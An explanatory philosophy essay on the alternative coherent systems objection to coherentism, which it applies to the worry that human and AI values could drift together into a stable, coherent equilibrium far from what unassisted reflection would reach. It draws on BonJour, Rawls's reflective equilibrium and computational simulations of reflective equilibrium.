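# The Alternative Coherent Systems Objection to Human and AI Values That Drift Together

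## Coherence, reflective equilibrium and the loop between people and AI

In epistemology, the study of knowledge and justification, the alternative coherent systems objection holds that many incompatible sets of beliefs can fit together equally well, so coherence alone cannot show which set is right. The objection applies to values as well as to beliefs about the world, and AI makes it a practical concern because developers train AI systems on what people write and approve of, and people's values shift in turn as they use those systems. People's values and those of AI systems could settle into a stable, coherent arrangement that is far from what people would have reached by reflecting without AI. Whether its coherence would count in the arrangement's favour depends on what coherence is and what it can justify, a question that goes back at least to the British idealist philosophers of the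 late nineteenth century.

### The regress problem

Suppose a woman believes that tomorrow is Wednesday because today is Tuesday and Wednesday comes after Tuesday. These reasons support her belief only if she has good reason to believe them, and whatever reasons she gives for them will need reasons as well. The chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, go on forever or loop back on itself. This is called the regress problem. *Coherentism in Epistemology*, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that uses the Wednesday example, traces the argument back to Aristotle.

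Foundationalists hold that the chain of justification stops at basic beliefs, which need no support from other beliefs. "I have a headache" is a typical candidate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. Descartes wanted foundations that nobody could doubt, but very few beliefs meet that standard, and they contain too little to support everything else people think they know. Moderate foundationalists therefore allow basic beliefs that may turn out to be wrong.

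Coherentists reject the picture of justification as a chain. Bending the chain into a loop would not help, because someone who supports C with B, and B with A, cannot then support A with C, the belief in doubt. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), one of the main modern defences of coherentism, Laurence BonJour answered that justification belongs primarily to whole systems of beliefs. A single belief is justified by its place in a coherent system, much as each brick in an arch supports the others and rests on them.

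Coherentism is a minority view among epistemologists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, moral philosophy is probably the only field where it is widely accepted, so any weakness in it matters more for values than for, say, physics.

### What coherence requires

Consistency is the least of it. The beliefs that Joan is sitting, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that tomorrow is Wednesday do not contradict one another, but they have nothing to do with one another either. Compare a detective's beliefs in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*:

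- A: John was at the scene when the robbery took place.
- B: John owns a gun of the type the robber used.
- C: John paid a large sum into his bank account the next day.

None of these beliefs follows logically from the other two, but each makes the others more likely. The philosopher C. I. Lewis used this kind of support to define coherence in 1946. On his definition, a set is coherent when each member is more probable given all the rest than it is without them. For A, that means P(A | B and C) > P(A), and the same must hold for B and C.

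BonJour thought coherence had too many aspects to capture in a single formula, so he gave five criteria instead. *Lectures on Bonjour’s The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5* (Hauptli, 2013) discusses each in turn. The detective can illustrate all five.

1. The system must be logically consistent. She cannot also believe that John was abroad at the time.
2. It should be probabilistically consistent. Believing that John did it, and also that it is extremely improbable that he did it, is no outright contradiction, but it makes the system less coherent.
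3. Inferential connections between beliefs add coherence, and more so the more numerous and the stronger they are.
4. Coherence falls when the system splits into clusters with few links between them, as it would if half her case file concerned some other crime.
5. Unexplained anomalies also lower it. A careful witness who saw a robber a foot taller than John would be one.

BonJour left it largely open how to combine these criteria into an overall judgment. One system can have both more connections and more anomalies than another, and his theory gives no way to weigh one against the other. Even the first criterion, consistency, is harder to apply than it looks. Hauptli quotes the epistemologist Alvin Goldman, who says that an ideal computer working at the limits of physics would need about twenty billion years to check whether 138 independent beliefs are consistent using a truth table, the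 textbook method. In practice, people judge coherence by intuition, among a few related beliefs at a time.

Coherentism about justification is easy to confuse with the coherence theory of truth, which is much bolder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* describes the latter as the view that a proposition's truth consists in its coherence with some specified set of propositions. The rival correspondence theory ties truth to objective features of the world. Many philosophers find the coherence theory too permissive, because "I am a coffee cup" coheres with "I am in the kitchen cupboard" and "I weigh seven ounces". Its defenders reply that the only sets that count are those that somebody actually believes, or would believe at the end of inquiry.

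BonJour accepted correspondence as the account of truth and treated coherence as evidence of it, so he had to show that coherent beliefs tend to be true. Brand Blanshard had argued in 1939 that nobody could show this. If truth were correspondence, he reasoned, a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might still fail to match reality, so coherence could not be the test of truth. Nicholas Rescher later pointed out that this follows only if the test has to be infallible.

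The same choice comes up with values. Someone who thinks coherence *makes* values right has little reason to question a fully coherent set that people sincerely hold, while someone who treats coherence as evidence can count it in the set's favor and still suspect that the whole set is mistaken.

### Reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers mostly know coherentism through reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts from her considered judgments, the moral verdicts she reaches when she is calm and reasonably well informed and has nothing to gain. She then looks for general principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she changes one or the other, and continues until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this as the dominant method in moral and political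 philosophy.

The trolley problem illustrates reflective equilibrium. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, she is on a footbridge and can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man into its path. Suppose she judges that diverting is right and pushing is wrong. She tries the principle "save as many lives as possible", which fits the first judgment but conflicts with the second. So she amends it to "save as many lives as possible, but never by using someone's death as the means". Her principle and judgments now agree. This is a narrow reflective equilibrium, because she fitted principles to her initial judgments and allowed only minor revisions.

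To reach a wide reflective equilibrium, she also has to weigh rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from outside ethics. In 2005 the philosopher Peter Singer offered one such theory, which starts from the fact that humans could kill at close quarters throughout their evolution but have been able to kill by diverting a trolley for only a century or two. On his account, evolution therefore left people with a strong emotional reaction to the push and none to the switch, and he considers that difference morally unimportant. Brain scans by Joshua Greene and colleagues (2001) fit part of his account, since areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered the footbridge than the switch.

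If Singer persuades her, she can drop her judgment about the footbridge and go back to the simple principle. If she thinks her reaction responds to something that matters, such as the wrong of treating a man as a tool, she can keep both the judgment and the amended principle. She may reach wide equilibrium either way. Rawls accepted that even a single person might have no unique equilibrium, and that the course of her reflection could affect which one she reached.

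Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version, added the condition that background theories must have some support of their own. If the bystander believed the evolutionary story only because she already wanted to approve of pushing, the story would make her views look better supported without adding any support.

### The loop between people and AI

People reflecting on their values have always drawn on outside views, and some of those views now come from AI systems. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed more than 400 papers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human goals and values. They criticised the common treatment of alignment as a fixed, one-way task, because people's values can also change as they use AI. Value co-evolution here means that two-way process repeated over time. An AI system's "values" here are the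 standards its answers follow, and the word implies nothing about an inner life.

A round of the loop starts with training. Anthropic trained Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on a mix of public internet text, other datasets and synthetic data. Developers commonly then have people score or compare a model's answers, and train it further to make the preferred kind more likely. According to Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026), the company may also train on users' chats if they allow it or send feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons.

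People then consult the models. About half of American adults use chatbots and 24% use them daily, according to Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, an essay from the Pew Research Center. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model changed people's own views on policy.

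People's changed views then enter training data through what they write and the ratings they give. Direct evidence for this step is thin. Bestvater and colleagues ran an AI detector over 10,000 English-language webpages collected in July 2026 and found strong signs of AI authorship on 10% of them. The share was 35% among pages dated after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, although the Pew Research Center cautions that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code and that these are not a random sample. False alarms probably explain little of the rise, since the detector flagged only about 1% of .com pages from early 2021. But the study measured authorship, and a page written by a chatbot need not reflect a change in anyone's views. The figures do show that AI output becomes part of the text available for future training, whether or not it has influenced anyone first.

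The loop also invites a mistake that is central to *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025). When a model's answer matches a user's opinion, she tends to take the match as independent support, even though the model may have learned that opinion from her and people like her. She counts the same evidence twice and becomes more confident, and the next round of training picks up her increased confidence. Daniels's condition then fails across a whole population, and people may not notice because they take the model's agreement for a second opinion. Qiu and colleagues worry that this could lead to lock-in, a state in which one set of beliefs or values has become dominant and very hard to change.

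A smaller, faster version of the loop needs no retraining. An assistant with memory can adjust to one person from conversation to conversation while she adjusts to it. Qiu and colleagues think this personalisation merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

In either version, people and AI can undergo joint drift, meaning that their values stay close together while both move away from some third point. Comparing a model's answers with its users' current opinions will not reveal this drift, because the comparison measures only the gap between people and AI, which stays small.

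### Agreement, coherence and stability

Agreement, coherence and stability are separate properties, though they are easy to mistake for a single good sign when people and AI get along well. People and AI agree when their values match. A set of values is coherent when the values in it are consistent and support and explain one another. Values are stable when they stay roughly the same over time.

A person and an AI can agree without their shared views being coherent or stable. For example, a user's opinions about honesty might contradict each other and change from week to week, and an assistant that adapts to her every time would still always agree with her.

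A person's values can be coherent without being stable or matching their AI assistant's answers. For example, someone might exchange a well-ordered religious ethic for an equally well-ordered Marxist one, then abandon that too, while their assistant's answers fit none of them. Hauptli (2013), in *Lectures on Bonjour’s The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8*, reports BonJour's general point that a system of beliefs can be coherent at each moment and still change radically over time. BonJour thought coherence gave strong reason to believe a system true only if the system also settled down and stayed fairly stable while new observations kept coming in.

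Opinions can become stable without people agreeing, a familiar result in research on how opinions spread. In a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, which Tomašev and colleagues draw on, people move towards their neighbours' opinions but remain partly anchored to their own initial opinions. They typically end up in lasting disagreement. An AI system in this model can likewise disagree with its users indefinitely, and the model doesn't require any party's opinions to form a coherent whole.

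Agreement between users and their AI assistants deserves particular suspicion because it keeps people coming back. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, the chance that someone uses her assistant depends only on how closely its picture of her values matches the values she holds. Use stays high even when the user and assistant have both drifted from the values of the society around them, which the researchers call a trust trap.

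Joint drift can end with people and AI sharing values that are coherent and have stopped changing. This is a jointly drifted equilibrium if those values are also far from where unassisted reflection (the moral thinking people would have done without AI influence) would have led. People in this state could confirm that their values are shared, coherent and stable, and still have no measure of how far those values had drifted.

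## The objection stated as an argument

### Fairy tales and the coherence theory

The objection began as an argument about truth. In *Philosophical Essays* (1910), Bertrand Russell attacked the theory that truth consists in coherence, and one of his examples was the claim that Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder. William Stubbs was a Victorian bishop and historian who was never hanged. But a storyteller could invent a crime, a trial and an execution that fit together well, and the coherence theory would then seem to make the hanging true. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, philosophers still call the standard objection to the theory the "Bishop Stubbs objection". In *The Analysis of Mind*, Russell complained that nobody had even tried to show that false propositions, like those in a novel, cannot form a consistent whole.

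Moritz Schlick, the founder of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, raised this objection against Otto Neurath, another member. Neurath held that scientists may revise any statement, including their records of what they have observed. Schlick (1934), in *The Foundation of Knowledge*, replied that if every statement is open to revision, truth can only be the agreement of statements with one another, and then a fairy tale without contradictions is as true as a chemistry textbook. He first imagined setting his tale on a distant star, where no observation could conflict with it. He then argued that even this was unnecessary, because if agreement is all that matters, he could insist that everyone else adapt their statements to his story.

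Schlick also showed how easily rival coherent systems arise. Suppose one witness puts John at the robbery at nine o'clock and another puts him in a restaurant across town at nine. The detective can make her file consistent by discarding either statement, but each choice leaves her with a different story. Schlick pointed out that a rule to keep whichever statement requires fewer changes elsewhere needs a list of statements to start from. If the list includes everything anyone has ever asserted, it includes jokes and lies. His own solution was to consider where statements come from and keep those that originate in observation. He thought this also explains why people reasonably accept a fact of geography that everyone reports. They know roughly how such reports come about, and without that knowledge, the number of people repeating them would give little reason to believe them.

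A stricter definition of coherence still allows rival systems. A. C. Ewing, also writing in 1934, required that a coherent set be consistent and that each belief in it follow logically from the others taken together, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coherentism. If P and Q are logically independent, the set {P, Q, P-and-Q} meets this definition, because it is consistent and each member follows from the other two. Replacing P with not-P throughout produces a set that contradicts the first but has the same internal logical relations, so Ewing's definition counts both sets as coherent.

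On looser definitions of coherence, this trick usually fails. John's gun and his sudden money make it more likely that he was at the scene, so if the detective writes "John was not at the scene", the account fits together less well than before. BonJour made the same point in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, though, as Hauptli notes, rival systems still seemed a real possibility. A rival system just needs a more elaborate story, such as one in which John's brother borrowed the gun, robbed the shop while John was at home, and paid him to keep quiet.

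### Isolation and circularity

BonJour's book treats the alternative systems objection as one of three standard objections to coherentism. Another is the input objection, more often called the isolation objection. Coherence depends on how beliefs relate to one another, so a perfectly coherent system could have lost touch with the world. *Lecture 17* (2025), a handout for an epistemology course, illustrates this with "Magic Feldman", a man who has all the beliefs of the basketball player Magic Johnson and all the experiences of the philosopher Richard Feldman. He might believe he is running down a court while seeing a seminar room. If Johnson's beliefs are coherent, so are Magic Feldman's, because they are the same beliefs. The third objection, about truth, is a demand for some reason to think that coherent beliefs are likely to be true, and the other two make that demand harder to meet.

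Isolation is a problem even if there is only one coherent system, and two systems can conflict even if neither is isolated from the world. For example, two historians might work from the same archive of letters and write incompatible accounts of why a war began, each of which explains all the letters.

Circularity is a separate problem, because it concerns how the parts of a single system support each other. If BonJour was right that justification belongs to whole systems, then no coherent system is viciously circular. But this holds equally for coherent systems that contradict each other, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

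All of these faults can occur when people consult AI. If a woman cites her assistant's answers to support opinions it learned from her, her reasoning is circular. If a community works out its views on farming with its AI advisers and nobody checks what happens on a farm, its views are isolated. Suppose two communities avoid both mistakes. They are well informed and their background theories have independent support, but their values conflict, and each community's values are as coherent as the other's. Only the alternative coherent systems objection applies to them.

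### BonJour's reply

BonJour tried to deal with isolation and rival systems by adding the Observation Requirement. It says that a justified system of beliefs about the world must contain cognitively spontaneous beliefs (beliefs that arise without inference) that the system itself counts as likely to be true. For example, the detective looks up from her desk and finds herself believing that it is raining. She can defend this belief from inside her system because it came to her through sight, in good light, and she has reason to think that beliefs of that sort are usually true. BonJour insisted that spontaneous beliefs have no credibility of their own, since otherwise they would be the foundations he was trying to do without.

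BonJour added that somebody must hold the system and keep it coherent in the long run. This rules out Schlick's fairy tale, because a story on paper receives no observations. *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (Hauptli, 2013) lists two further conditions. The system must be more coherent than any alternative that also meets the Observation Requirement, and the believer must have some grasp of that fact. BonJour argued that under these conditions critics can claim only that there might be two rivals, or conceivably more, rather than that there will always be indefinitely many. He called this weaker claim a "very weak objection".

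He trusted long-run coherence because it is easily lost. The detective's system yields predictions all day about the weather, the contents of her desk and her colleagues' behaviour, and any of them could fail. If the system were badly wrong, she would have to keep revising it. So if it stays both coherent and stable for years, the best explanation is that it roughly matches the world.

BonJour argued that rival systems are just as much a problem for other theories of justification. Robert Fogelin, whom Hauptli quotes, objected that a sceptic can take a difficulty shared by all the theories as a reason to reject them all. *Coherentism Discomposed* poses a dilemma about the Observation Requirement. On one reading, the requirement is compatible with coherentism but does not guarantee any input from experience, and on the other, it guarantees that input but is no longer coherentist.

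Hunter (1988), in *Laurence Bonjour, The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, asked which alternatives a system of beliefs must beat on coherence for those beliefs to be justified. If the alternatives include everything historians and scientists have produced, nobody's beliefs are justified, since anyone could assemble a more coherent system from that work. If they include only alternatives that seem reasonable given what a person already believes, she can never be justified in adopting a radically different system. Yet a charismatic guru or a blow on the head might leave her with beliefs that fit together better than her old ones. Hunter doubted that she could honestly regard her new views as a triumph of reason, given how she acquired them. The same doubt applies if an AI adviser changed her beliefs instead of a guru.

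BonJour himself eventually gave up coherentism. In *Haack on Justification and Experience*, BonJour (1997) concedes that the objection "recurs all over again", because a rival system can contain its own claims about spontaneous beliefs and their reliability, and can describe the world in almost any way one likes. He had answered that such beliefs would not actually occur if someone tried to live by an invented system. But to know whether they occur, a person has to be directly aware of her own beliefs as she has them, and a strict coherentist cannot appeal to that awareness. She can appeal only to further beliefs about her beliefs, which may or may not cohere. Two years later he called coherentism "pretty obviously untenable, indeed hopeless" (quoted in *Coherentism*).

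This concession was about pure coherentism, and BonJour still expected the correct theory to be largely coherentist. Observation still reduces the number of rival theories about the world, whichever school of epistemology best explains how. The next question is whether anything similarly reduces the number of rival value systems.

### What could play the part of observation?

The obvious candidate is a spontaneous moral reaction. A woman sees a boy kick a dog and immediately thinks this is wrong, without inferring it from a principle. Her reaction may conflict with the principles she holds, so it can upset her system of values much as an unexpected observation upsets a theory. Reflective equilibrium depends on such reactions, after people have thought them over.

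The resemblance weakens when we ask what causes the detective's belief and the woman's reaction. The detective believes it is raining partly because it is raining. But the woman's upbringing and the sympathy humans evolved to feel may fully explain her reaction to the kick, so we need not suppose that she detected a moral fact. Some philosophers think people do detect moral facts, but nobody can confirm this by simple observation, as one can confirm rain by looking out of the window. And if her principles and her reactions both come from the same upbringing, they will tend to fit together whether or not they are right. That shared origin would be a serious alternative to BonJour's explanation for lasting coherence, which is that the system matches something outside it.

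The woman's moral reaction is also harder to check. The detective can check for rain by holding her hand out of the window or asking a colleague who has just come in with a wet coat, but the woman can compare her reaction only with other moral judgments, her own or other people's, which may have the same origin as her reaction.

Observation may rule out values that depend on factual mistakes, but it does not seem to rule out others. The discovery that fish feel pain matters to anyone who thinks pain is bad wherever it occurs. Someone who cares only about human pain can accept the discovery without changing her values.

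AI adds another difficulty. If AI advisers have helped to form people's reactions as well as their principles, the reactions are a poor test of the principles, just as witnesses are a poor test of the detective's theory if the theory can change what they remember. Stability is also weaker evidence. BonJour took it seriously because new observations kept threatening to break up the system. Values that have stayed the same for years may be well founded, or they may have gone unchallenged because people's assistants mostly agree with them.

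### Credence without credibility

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt applied the worry to people's starting judgments. He complained that nobody had given a reason to think that how firmly a person holds a moral belief (its credence) corresponds to how much it deserves to be believed (its credibility). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes this complaint in its entry on reflective equilibrium. If a person is confident of ten judgments and none of them deserves her confidence, adjusting them until they agree will give her a coherent system that deserves no more confidence than they did and could be fiction.

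The loop between people and AI could widen the gap Brandt described between credence and credibility. When a user counts the same evidence twice because her assistant agrees with her, her credence rises but her opinion becomes no more credible. Setting aside hesitant judgments, as Rawls allowed, would make this worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint, uncertain pull towards equality. If he drops his hesitant judgments at the outset, he loses the ones that might have changed his mind. In a population whose assistants strengthen common opinions, people would discard their hesitant doubts about those opinions first.

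In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath gave the most extreme example, the judgment that killing at random is morally required. They pointed out that it could qualify as a considered judgment, because Rawls's conditions restrict how a person reaches a judgment but not its content. Someone who starts from it can look for principles that fit, perhaps that everyone ought to face the same chance of sudden death, and adjust their other views to match. One remedy is to admit only judgments that already have some justification. But that justification would not come from the fit between judgments and principles, so the method would no longer rest on coherence alone.

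Most defenders of reflective equilibrium reject such a filter. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, argue that people do not need to select their judgments in advance. To select them, a person would need standards for good judgments, and those standards are among the things she is supposed to examine. Defenders add that wide reflective equilibrium would expose the man to every serious argument against random killing, and that few people would still hold the judgment after hearing them. If he does, they compare him to a scientist who starts with an unshakeable belief in creationism. The scientist's findings will be unreasonable, but the fault is his and not that of scientific method.

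The comparison with the scientist is less reassuring than it sounds. Fossils and rocks are evidence against the creationist whether or not he accepts them, and other scientists can use them to show where he went wrong. The dispute is over whether anything counts against the random killer in the same way. The appeal to wide reflection is better, because it does make the killer's position hard to maintain. It would be less effective against a milder, more widely shared value that a whole society could examine from every side and still keep.

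Coherentists also have a more relaxed reply, which *Lecture 17* gives as the standard one. If two people hold contradictory beliefs, each as part of an equally self-supporting system, it seems right to say that each is justified in her own belief, given everything else she believes. This is a good answer for many purposes, such as explaining how two careful jurors can reasonably disagree. But moral progress requires values to improve, and both sides can be justified in their values without anyone knowing which side has improved.

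### The argument about AI

With these pieces in place, the objection to values that drift together has four premises:

1. Many incompatible systems of values are coherent and stable.
2. People and AI systems could settle together in one that is far from where unassisted reflection would have led.
3. That distance is a reason for concern.
4. Coherence cannot rank the candidates.

The conclusion is that people and AI cannot use coherence to distinguish drift from progress. Even if their values have come to fit together well, those values may have changed without improving.

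Premise 1 is that many systems of values could be both coherent and stable. The argument needs more than one, because otherwise reaching a coherent and stable system would mean reaching the only one there is. BonJour thought the objection was weak if there might be only two rival systems, which was reasonable in his case because observation had already eliminated the rest. But two are enough here if one is the system people would have reached without AI and the other is the one they have reached with it.

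Premise 2 is about whether joint drift could happen, not whether it is likely or has begun. Someone might accept the premise and still consider the risk too small to bother with. Settling that disagreement requires evidence about how AI systems and their users affect each other.

Premise 3 is deliberately modest. People who reflected without any help from AI have defended slavery, so values aren't proven wrong just because they differ from what people would conclude unassisted. The difference may still be a reason to examine those values more closely. Someone who believes that coherence *makes* values right will probably reject even this weaker claim.

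Premise 4 is the boldest, but it can hold even if the candidates are not all equally coherent. Two systems might be hard to compare, since BonJour's criteria have no agreed weights. Or one might clearly be more coherent without being better, just as a conspiracy theory can be tidier than the truth. Coherentists hope to show that measuring coherence properly rules out at least some rivals. The premise also allows incoherence to count as a fault. People who prosecute cruelty to dogs but enjoy bear-baiting, and cannot explain the difference, have a problem to resolve whatever the right values are.

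### Two invented societies

Imagine two societies, Larkmoor and Askham, whose people have relied on AI advisers for forty years.

When the advisers arrived, most people in Larkmoor ate meat every day and gave little thought to how farmers kept their pigs and hens. They now give animal suffering much more weight. They have closed the intensive farms, pay more for food, and allow painful experiments on animals only in research on serious diseases. When asked why, they say that pain is bad for whoever feels it, that animals feel it, and that convenience is a poor excuse for causing it.

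People in Askham used to take advice when they felt like it. They now think it wrong to decide anything important without consulting an AI adviser. Nobody has to follow the advice, but they consider it shameful to marry, agree to surgery or vote without asking for it. They reason that important decisions affect other people, that it is wrong to be careless with other people's lives, and that deciding without seeking the best advice available is careless, much like driving at night without headlights.

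In both societies the values are consistent and support one another. They have barely changed in the past ten years, the advisers' answers follow them, and hardly anyone wants to go back. We can assume for now that neither society would have reached its present values without AI. Each has some awkward cases. Larkmoor has to decide what it owes to a rabbit that a fox is about to eat, and Askham has to decide what to say about emergencies that leave no time to ask. Philosophers in both places have answers to these questions, and their answers are about equally good.

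Many readers will feel that Larkmoor has made progress and Askham has lost something. They may be right, but their feeling comes from what they already think about animals and independence, not from the coherence of the two systems. Another reader might worry about poor families in Larkmoor who can no longer afford eggs, and think Askham has only turned prudence into a duty. Both societies may have progressed, or neither.

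Whether to keep Askham's rule is an important decision, so the rule requires people who doubt it to ask an adviser, and the advisers' answers follow Askham's values. By BonJour's criteria this is a strength, because it adds a connection between the values and the way people arrive at them, but an outsider may see it as a reason for suspicion. People in Larkmoor are free to think about animals without consulting anyone, although after forty years the advisers have probably had some influence on what people there feel when they see a hen in a cage.

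## How many stable value systems are there?

Larkmoor and Askham are invented, and anyone can invent two societies with opposed values and call both coherent, so Premise 1 needs better support. Philosophers have argued for decades about a closely related question, whether people who reach reflective equilibrium would agree. Peter Singer objected in 1974 that they might not, and Rawls declined to guess. For a long time neither side could offer much beyond plausible stories, because nobody had specified exactly how people adjust their judgments and principles to fit each other. Since 2021 a few philosophers have implemented the method as a computer program and counted the outcomes it produces.

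### Reflective equilibrium as a calculation

The first of these programs comes from *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021). In its model, a topic is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, plus a set of arguments that determine which sentences follow from which. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. Her *theory* is a set of principles chosen from the same list, and its content is everything that follows from them. Her theory must be consistent. Her commitments may conflict in ways she has not yet noticed, but she can never accept both a sentence and its negation.

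A score, Z, measures how good her position is overall:

Z = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness

Account is high when the content of her theory closely matches her commitments. Systematicity is high when a few principles have many consequences. Faithfulness falls when she drops or reverses her initial commitments, but not when she adds new ones. All three range from 0 to 1, and the weights (the alphas) add up to 1.

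The person reflects by keeping her commitments fixed and picking the theory that gives the highest score, then keeping that theory fixed and picking the commitments that give the highest score. She repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues proved that she always reaches such a point and that her score never falls on the way.

She may still miss the best position, because she never changes her theory and her commitments in the same step. Beisbart and colleagues therefore define a stricter state, a full equilibrium, in which no other position has a higher score, given where she started, and her theory implies all her commitments and nothing else. This is a demanding version of the coherence in premise 1. It is also stable in a limited sense, since more reflection on the same sentences and arguments would give her no reason to change her position.

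### A trolley problem with two solutions

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences about trolley cases:

1. It is wrong for a judge to frame and execute an innocent woman, even if rioters will otherwise kill five hostages.
2. A bystander may divert the trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
3. A bystander must not push a man off the bridge to save the five.
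4. A person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

Sentence 4 implies sentences 1 and 3, and it implies that sentence 2 is false. Suppose a woman starts out accepting sentences 1, 2 and 3. Freivogel gives account a weight of 0.55, systematicity 0.35 and faithfulness 0.10. Her best first step is to adopt sentence 4 as her theory, since it covers two of her three judgments. She then adjusts her commitments, accepting sentence 4 and deciding that the bystander may not divert the trolley after all. No further change would raise her score, and she has reached a full equilibrium.

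She could have kept all three judgments instead. Nothing on the list implies all three, so her theory would have to state each one separately, and she would have to reject sentence 4. The table compares the two outcomes using Beisbart and colleagues' formulas. Its last row uses another set of weights that Freivogel tried.

| | Give up sentence 2 | Keep sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Sentence 4 | Sentences 1, 2 and 3 |
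| Account | 1 | 1 |
| Systematicity | 1 | 0.75 |
| Faithfulness | 0.9375 | 1 |
| Z with weights 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.9938 | 0.9125 |
| Z with weights 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 0.9725 | 0.9750 |

Account is perfect in both columns. Keeping sentence 2 somewhat reduces systematicity, because she needs three principles instead of one, while giving it up slightly reduces faithfulness. Keeping it is the better of these two outcomes only if faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity. The second set of weights meets this condition, and under those weights keeping all three judgments is also a full equilibrium.

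Beisbart and colleagues leave open which weights are right. The method itself may require particular weights, the right weights may vary with the topic, or each person may be free to choose her own. If people can choose, two of them could start from the same judgments, accept the same arguments, make no mistakes and still disagree about whether to divert the trolley.

Fixing the weights does not always leave a single stable system either. In another of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, a person starts with five commitments. One principle covers the first three and another covers the last three, but the two principles contradict each other. Because the example is symmetrical, choosing either principle leads to a full equilibrium with the same score. The program picks one at random.

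### Many starting points, fewer end points

A philosopher can choose small examples to suit either side, so Freivogel had a computer generate 13,000 topics at random. Each topic had seven sentences, their negations, and five to eight arguments. The sentences had no subject matter, only logical relations to one another. The program drew two different sets of starting commitments for each topic, which gave 26,000 runs. Each pair of runs is like two people who accept the same arguments but start with different judgments.

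Of the 26,000 runs, 13,621 reached a full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those (77%) had only one they could reach. In the rest, ties along the way meant that the same starting point could lead to several. Agreement between people was much rarer. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each person had exactly one full equilibrium, only 648 (27%) shared the same one.

This is a strict test, since two people can agree about much without agreeing about everything. Freivogel therefore also checked whether pairs of positions were compatible, meaning that someone could accept both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Of the pairs that started out incompatible, 27% became compatible, while 17% of the initially compatible pairs became incompatible.

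Reflection increased agreement, but in more than two thirds of pairs, the final positions still contradicted each other. People resolving their own inconsistencies may explain part of the increase, because a starting position that contradicts itself counts as incompatible with every other position. On a finer measure of agreement, where identical positions score 1, the average rose only from 0.46 to 0.57.

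A second set of runs tested the charge that "anything goes" with reflective equilibrium. Freivogel took 30 random topics and started the program from every possible set of commitments, 2,186 for each topic. A median of 870 starting points per topic led to a full equilibrium, and the median number of different equilibria they reached was 22. If the charge were right, there would be nearly as many equilibria as starting points that led to one.

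Yet in all 30 topics, every sentence belonged to some equilibrium and its negation belonged to another. Reflection eliminated most combinations of commitments but no single commitment. In moral terms, a person could not go on believing that all pain matters, that hens feel pain and that nothing done to a hen matters. But she could keep any one of these beliefs if she gave up another.

People seem to converge more when they give more weight to systematicity, the preference for a few far-reaching principles. When Freivogel varied the weights, the median number of end points was 55 with systematicity at 0.10, 32 or 33 at 0.20, 22 at 0.35 and 16 at 0.55. Freivogel thinks critics of reflective equilibrium have underrated this effect, and the figures support this. But everyone in these simulations wants simple principles to the same degree. Someone who thinks morality consists of several duties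 that no single principle explains would give systematicity a low weight, and it is hard to show that she would be wrong. Even with systematicity at 0.55, every sentence and its negation appeared among the equilibria for every topic.

Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify more than one view and adds, following T. M. Scanlon and others, that people who discover they have reached very different views have a reason to reconsider. This could help Larkmoor and Askham, which can send each other visitors. It helps less against joint drift, because the people who would have reached other values by unassisted reflection do not exist, so nobody will meet them and be prompted to reconsider.

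Defenders of coherence can argue from these results that coherence rules out most of the positions people might start from. The objection still stands, because two incompatible end points are enough to support it.

A person's starting commitments often determine which stable value system she reaches, but not always. In one topic Freivogel describes, a typical end point could be reached from 23 different sets of starting commitments. An AI adviser could therefore change a few of a person's early judgments without affecting where she ends up. If it changes enough of them, or the wrong one, she may end up somewhere else. Faithfulness to the judgments she had when she began to reflect will not bring her back, because those include any she had already picked up from the adviser.

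### Reflecting one case at a time

People usually react to cases as they meet them and adjust their principles if they have to, rather than comparing every possible theory before choosing one. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models this piecemeal reflection in a community of ten simulated people who each work alone.

In their model, a case is a list of five features, each present or absent. A principle has a central case and a tolerance, which is the maximum number of features by which another case can differ and still fall under the principle. For a lie, the features might be that the statement is false, that the speaker knows it is false, that the speaker means to deceive, that the lie harms the listener, and that the listener would object if they knew. Suppose a man's principle is that a lie with all five features is wrong, and so is anything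 that differs from it in at most two. A lie told to keep a birthday party secret has only the first three features, so his principle counts it as wrong, but it seems fine to him.

He can dismiss his intuition, lower the tolerance, choose a different central case or put the problem off. Baumgaertner and Lassiter gave each simulated person a tendency to respond in a particular way. They also made sure that everyone would reach an equilibrium, partly by never letting anyone reopen a decided case.

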